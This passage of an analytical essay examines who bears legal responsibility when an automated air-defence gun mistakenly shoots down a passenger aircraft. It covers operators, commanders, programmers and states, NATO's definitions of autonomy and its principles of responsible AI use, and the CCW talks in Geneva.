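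It can also be hard to say what a commander should have known. In 2026 The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, published a commentary about an officer who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike that a partner's AI system has recommended, and whose lawyer has 30 seconds to advise. The commentary complained that published Australian doctrine did not yet set out what standard such a commander must meet. Without a standard, a court would find it difficult to decide whether the officer had been careless. The commentary concerns AI recommendations, not weapons that fire by themselves, but its complaint applies to both.

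### The operator with seconds to act

Haider doubts that an operator is liable if the time between the alert and the shot is too short to check whether the threat is real and the attack lawful. This seems right. According to an ICRC working paper (2019), a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene and a means of doing so to have control. The operator at the airbase has a stop button, but he has only five seconds and a screen that marks the aircraft as hostile, so blaming him would mean punishing him for the design of his post.

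If the operator had 30 seconds and a display showing a civilian transponder signal, he would have much less of an excuse. His liability therefore depends on decisions other people made before his shift began. Stopping the gun at every doubtful alert is not a safe default, because sooner or later a real rocket will get through.

Requiring the operator to approve each shot would not help much by itself. Moyes told the ICRC meeting that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, does not have substantive control. Participants there also asked whether weapons such as C-RAM leave people enough time to intervene. A speaker replied that C-RAM operated only for limited periods. That limits the number of shots a crew must supervise but does not give them more time to judge each one.

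If a five-second veto is too short to work as a safeguard, the people who accepted it as one should be questioned. They may include the commander, the officials who bought the gun and the engineers who designed its controls.

### Software faults that no single programmer could predict

Large teams write and modify the software of modern weapons. Haider points out that each member understands only part of it and may be unable to predict how one piece of code will interact with the rest. He concludes that holding one person liable is probably not feasible unless there is evidence of deliberate sabotage.

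At the airbase, one programmer might have written code that removes an aircraft from the list of civilian flights when it leaves its planned route. Another might have written code that treats any unlisted object descending towards the base as a threat. Each rule is defensible alone, but together they would cause the system to target a diverted passenger aircraft descending towards the base.

Haider is right about the two programmers, but others might still have found the fault. Engineers test whole systems because parts that work separately can fail together, and aircraft often divert around storms. The people who planned the tests, certified the software or carried out the legal review could have asked what the gun would do with a diverted aircraft. Haider's list of commander, operator and programmer omits these people and the manufacturer. Moyes wanted accountability to extend to the wider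 system that produces and maintains a weapon and supplies information about where it will operate.

That wider responsibility may lead to a dismissal, a lost contract or a civil claim. It will rarely lead to a war-crimes conviction, because the harm can occur without anyone in the chain intending to attack civilians. US law also gives defence contractors some protection from civil liability.

### State responsibility

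Paola Gaeta, a professor of law at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, explained to the ICRC meeting that a state can be responsible for a breach of international law even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Criminal law requires a guilty mind, but state responsibility requires only a breach that is attributable to the state, for example because someone acting on its behalf committed it. The state then owes full reparation, including compensation.

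A state can escape responsibility by proving *force majeure*, roughly an irresistible or unforeseen event that made compliance impossible. Gaeta said that an ordinary malfunction would not qualify, but that a completely unexpected incident might if no reasonable precaution could have guarded against it. The airbase's state would be unlikely to succeed with this defence, since both storms and software faults are foreseeable. The conduct of the gun's crew would also be easy to attribute to the state, because they are its soldiers.

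Gaeta concluded that autonomous weapons create no gap in state responsibility, and thought that the prospect of paying compensation could deter states from deploying unlawful ones. The argument is convincing on attribution, but a civilian death does not by itself prove a breach. The state could argue that its crew took every feasible step to verify the target and that the shooting was a lawful mistake. To rebut this, the victims' government would need the gun's data logs, test results and maintenance records, most of which are held by the state that used it.

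Haider does not consider in either of his own articles whether a state is responsible for the harm its weapon causes. In 2018 he says that states have a duty to review their weapons, but he discusses liability only for individuals. The study's introduction says it will discuss "potential consequences and responsibilities" but does not name who would bear them. Leaving out state responsibility is a serious omission for an alliance, because the state is the party most likely to be held responsible for the airbase shooting.

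### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some lawyers and campaigners argue that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. A court can convict a soldier who deliberately shoots civilians, but if an autonomous weapon attacks them, the machine cannot stand trial, the programmer was far from the battlefield, and the commander neither ordered nor wanted the attack. They say it would be unfair to punish people for something they did not control, so nobody is punished and unlawful attacks become more likely.

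Gaeta illustrated the puzzle for the ICRC meeting with Random Darknet Shopper, a program made by a group of Swiss artists. It had a regular budget to spend on hidden online markets, and its purchases included ten Ecstasy pills and a fake Hungarian passport. The artists had built a program that might buy such items, although they did not choose these purchases themselves.

She thought the machine could not be guilty, because criminal law presupposes human action. She also thought that a commander's causal link to an attack would be no harder to prove with an autonomous weapon than with a human subordinate. The difficulty is the commander's state of mind. She read the Rome Statute as allowing the ICC to convict only a commander who intended the violation or knew with certainty that it would happen. Additional Protocol I requires its parties to punish "wilful" attacks on civilians, and the international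 tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted that word to include indirect intent, where a person accepts the risk of the result. A national court could therefore convict someone whom the ICC could not.

On this reading, the airbase commander's liability depends on what he knew. If he read the reports about late flight data and left the gun in automatic mode anyway, a national court might find that he accepted the risk of shooting down a civilian aircraft. If he never read them, he was careless but did not knowingly accept that risk, so only military discipline or national negligence laws could apply. If there were no reports and the tests had gone well, he probably committed no offence.

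Gaeta's argument narrows the gap in criminal responsibility, but it doesn't settle how large a risk a commander must accept to be liable. Every commander knows that a weapon can make mistakes. If any known risk were enough, a commander who switched on an air-defence gun would be a war criminal whenever it hit a civilian by mistake. If the risk has to be substantial, nobody will be criminally liable for the rare errors of a well-tested weapon. The second reading is more sensible, so some gap will remain.

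But human soldiers can leave the same gap in criminal responsibility. A gunner who honestly mistook the aircraft for an attacker, after doing all he could to check, would not be a war criminal either. The airbase case is therefore weak evidence that autonomy creates a special problem. The argument is stronger where the weapon does something that would be a crime if a person did it knowingly. Suppose the gun's sensors correctly identify a passenger aircraft, but a fault makes the gun fire anyway. A gunner who knowingly fired on a passenger aircraft would face trial. When the automated gun does it, prosecutors must look for someone who knew about the danger and accepted it, and there may be no such person.

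Sari's 2026 paper is about the duty to verify targets, but it has an uncomfortable implication for blame. If part of that duty continues after activation and only the weapon can carry it out, no human may be responsible for a failure at that stage. The ICRC demands that users make sure, at activation, that every possible strike will be lawful. This would at least identify someone who has to answer for the limits set on the weapon. At the airbase that would be the commander, who could meet the demand only by keeping the gun from firing at anything that might be a passenger aircraft.

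## How the study was used and what NATO adopted later

### Citations by other authors

Searches for the study's title and for Haider and Catarrasi's names on the web, the preprint server arXiv and the biomedical index PubMed found no citation from outside JAPCC, and no other author who had taken a definition, legal claim or example from the study. The searches did not cover CCW working papers or JAPCC's later books, and search engines often miss footnotes, so some citations may exist.

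Soon after the study came out, an officer used a much older NATO scale of autonomy in a student paper for the Canadian Forces College, *The Future Implications on the Battlefield by Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous UAS* (Gundermann, 2017). The four-level scale came from a 2004 study by the NATO Industrial Advisory Group, through which defence companies advise the alliance. A remotely controlled aircraft depends entirely on its operator, and an automated one reacts in limited ways fixed by its program. An autonomous non-learning system pursues a goal with some flexibility, but its rules keep it predictable. An autonomous learning system can change its own rules, within an outer set that it may not break. For autonomous weapons, Gundermann used a definition by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof.

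A single student paper is weak evidence about who read the study. But the 2004 scale shows that NATO had a proposal for levels of autonomy twelve years before JAPCC offered another. Haider and Catarrasi were still right that the alliance had no official definition, because an advisory group's report does not automatically enter NATO's glossary.

### JAPCC's own use

JAPCC's annual report for 2016 gives the study one paragraph, taken almost entirely from the study's introduction. The paragraph contains no findings and does not name any command that asked for the work or used it. The entry just before it, on a study of aircraft that hunt submarines, gives more detail. NATO's Maritime Command had requested that study, which produced four critical findings and 21 others. According to JAPCC, the command called it crucial to its reforms, and several nations cited it in classified documents used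 to obtain resources. The comparison is a little unfair, because the submarine study had been out for six months and the automation study for a few weeks at most. Still, the submarine entry shows that JAPCC reported such uses when it knew of them.

Haider returned to the subject in a December 2018 article, which opens with nearly the same sentences as the study but omits the one about NATO's common understanding against autonomous capabilities in lethal weapons. He adds that all the technology for a fully automated weapon already exists and only needs to be combined. His example is an unmanned combat aircraft with a current autopilot, sensors and guided munitions, plus software for air combat and target identification. It would replan its route as new weather or intelligence data arrived, predict an opponent's manoeuvres and engage targets on its own. He writes that the question is now what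 missions such weapons will have and what the consequences of their use will be, rather than whether anyone can or should build them.

The article covers the same legal topics as the study's outline, but it does not propose tiers or assess what NATO may accept. Its online text does not mention the study. Most of the later titles on Haider's JAPCC author page are about drones and defence against them, and none is about the law of autonomous weapons.

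The word "tiers" reappeared in 2022, when Haider and Schmidt wrote that a fully developed swarm would probably be at the upper end of "the autonomy tiers". They did not explain which tiers they meant or cite the study. They left autonomy out of the definition of a swarm that they proposed to NATO, because an observer can hardly tell how autonomous a group of drones is. They had given an early version of that proposal to NATO's joint capability group on unmanned aircraft in 2021, and JAPCC hosted workshops for the group. The searches found no similar record of the 2016 tiers being presented to a NATO group.

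### NATO's definition of an autonomous system

By 2020, NATO's glossary had entries for automated and autonomous systems, which Haider and Catarrasi had found missing from the 2015 edition. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) quote both definitions in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*. An automated system responds to inputs and "follows a predetermined set of rules to provide a predictable outcome". An autonomous system decides and acts to reach desired goals within defined parameters. It relies on acquired knowledge and an evolving awareness of the situation, and follows "an optimal but potentially unpredictable course of action".

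The study proposed a graded scale that would also show where autonomy begins. The glossary has only two categories, which it separates mainly by predictability. Its definitions cover systems in general, so a logistics program can be autonomous in the same sense as a missile. It also differs from the 2004 scale, which called a rule-following system autonomous even though its behaviour was predictable.

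Taddeo and Blanchard find NATO's definition too generic. The "desired goals" could be those of a government, a commander or the machine, and "situational awareness" could mean knowledge of the immediate surroundings or of the wider war. The word "decides" is also awkward for an alliance that wants people to remain responsible. Haider had objected to such language in 2012, and Israel told the CCW in 2018 that states should not regard weapons as "deciding" anything.

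The glossary did not give the allies a common definition either. Taddeo and Blanchard collected twelve official definitions dating from 2012 to 2020, several of them from NATO members. The table applies NATO's definition and six national ones to a Phalanx gun in automatic mode whose crew can stop it.

| Definition | What makes a system or weapon autonomous | Is Phalanx autonomous? |
|---|---|---|
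| NATO, 2020 | It chooses a potentially unpredictable course of action | Probably not |
| United States, 2012 | Once activated, it selects and engages targets without further human intervention, even if a person can override it | Yes |
| France, 2016 | It has no human supervision and no link to the chain of command | No |
| Netherlands, 2017 | It selects and engages targets, and nobody can stop an attack once launched | No |
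| Norway, 2017 | It finds and attacks targets without an operator, outside tight limits of space and time | No |
| United Kingdom, 2018 | It understands "higher-level intent and direction" | No |
| Germany, 2020 | It completely excludes people from decisions about its use | No |

Only the American definition clearly covers the gun, which Haider and Catarrasi placed almost at NATO's limit. All seven governments and institutions could therefore agree that lethal weapons should not be autonomous and still disagree about which weapons to give up.

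Under a demanding definition of autonomy, a state can also promise not to build autonomous weapons without giving up much. The campaign group Article 36 made this criticism of the United Kingdom, which had said that it had no plans to develop or acquire such weapons. If a weapon counts as autonomous only when it understands a commander's intent, the United Kingdom could keep its promise and still build many weapons that choose their own targets. The United Kingdom later adopted NATO's definition, but Taddeo and Blanchard report that it did not abandon its earlier ones.

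They also criticise the official definitions for neglecting the ability to adapt, since only the French and Chinese ones mention learning. The definition they propose sets a lower threshold for autonomy than NATO's. A system is autonomous if it can change its internal state in pursuit of a goal without another agent directly intervening, whether it follows written rules or learns. It may also be able to change its own rules, but the definition treats that as a separate property. This definition would have suited the study's purpose better than the glossary's, because a reviewer could record separately what the weapon does without people and whether its behaviour can change after testing.

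### NATO's principles of responsible use

Haider and Catarrasi had also found that NATO doctrine did not address the legal and ethical issues. In October 2021, NATO defence ministers adopted the alliance's first strategy on artificial intelligence, which contains six principles of responsible use. The revised strategy of July 2024 kept these principles.

The principle of lawfulness requires AI applications to comply with national and international law, including IHL and human rights law where they apply. Responsibility and accountability requires appropriate judgement and care, and clear human responsibility. Under explainability and traceability, people must be able to understand and review an application to an appropriate degree. Reliability requires developers to define an application's purpose and test it for that use throughout its life. Governability includes being able to detect unintended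 consequences and to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Bias mitigation requires steps to reduce unintended bias in the software and its data.

These principles fill part of the gap by committing the allies to a common position on law and ethics, but they are general policy and do not specify when a commander should use a particular weapon. Reliability is the most useful of the six for the automatic gun beside a civilian airport. If the makers had defined the gun's use as defence against rockets over closed airspace, using it beside a working airport would have required new tests. Governability helps less, because a stop button that disengages the gun meets the requirement even if the operator has only five seconds to press it. The principle of responsibility requires a responsible human but does not specify whether that is the operator, the commander or the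 official who approved the design.

The principles also apply only to artificial intelligence. An older gun that follows hand-written rules may fall outside them, although an error in its software can also kill passengers. The study examined high automation instead, which is a better scope for questions about law and responsibility.

The public summary of NATO's 2021 AI strategy does not cite the study. Five of the strategy's six principles closely resemble those that the US Department of Defense adopted for its own use of AI in 2020. The Pentagon is therefore a more likely source than JAPCC, though the resemblance does not prove that NATO borrowed from it.

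NATO's Science and Technology Organization, which coordinates defence research among the allies, published a report on meaningful human control in January 2026. Boardman and Butcher had already suggested, in a 2019 paper for one of the organisation's meetings, that control should be "appropriate" as well as meaningful. Taddeo and Blanchard summarise this as keeping people significantly involved in decisions without impairing the system's performance. Those two aims conflict for a gun that must fire within seconds, and the word "appropriate" does not specify which takes priority. The organisation's technical reports are research, not alliance policy, so the 2026 report does not by itself give NATO a binding standard of human control.

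### The talks in Geneva

The CCW talks have moved away from the kind of scale that the study proposed. At the first meeting in 2014, some experts wanted to measure autonomy by objective criteria, but many speakers thought it was too early for a definition. In 2017, states replaced the informal meetings with a formal group of governmental experts. In its 2018 report, quoted by Taddeo and Blanchard, the group warned that technical criteria alone might not be enough to set a general threshold, because autonomy is a spectrum, its meaning shifts as technology advances, and different functions of one weapon can have different degrees of it. The group recommended focusing on the human element in the use of force instead.

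That is a good reason to doubt that any set of tiers could have settled the matter. Tiers might still help NATO's engineers compare systems, but a treaty needs a rule about particular functions, especially the selection and attack of targets. The political scientist Heather Roff has pointed out that even "select" is ambiguous, because in the American definition it may or may not include detecting the target.

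Since 2023, the group has had a mandate to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding in advance whether it would be a binding treaty. Its chair has gathered these elements in a draft called the rolling text. In September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that draft. The statement showed considerable support but could not by itself start negotiations, because the CCW works by consensus and a few opponents can block a decision.

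The group met again from 31 August to 4 September 2026. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) cites a civil-society report on that session. The group's mandate required it to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026, where opening negotiations would also need consensus.

Several of the study's questions are still disputed. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) found no universally accepted definition, standard or benchmark for identifying a fully autonomous weapon. The most cited definition is the American one, which the Pentagon updated in 2023, and others have adopted similar wording that differs in detail and scope. A shared definition would not be enough by itself, since governments know the wording will determine which of their own weapons a treaty covers.

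States also disagree about whether existing law is sufficient. The United Kingdom held in 2019 that it is, but the ICRC disagrees. Russia argued in 2017 that people did not understand these weapons well enough to justify a preventive ban or restrictions. That argument is weaker now because states can study weapons in service, such as the V2U. Uncertainty about how a weapon will behave is also a reason to restrict its use.

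The disagreement over human control is partly about words. The US directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", whereas many other governments and campaigners want a duty of human control. A commander can exercise judgement by setting a weapon's area and targets before launch, but control may also require that someone can intervene afterwards. This difference could decide whether the automatic mode of a gun with a five-second warning remains legal.

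States have come closer to agreement on responsibility than on other issues. In 2019, they adopted the principle that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. But the principle does not specify which person is responsible when a weapon makes a mistake that nobody intended. Haider and Catarrasi had set out to discuss that question in the 2016 study.
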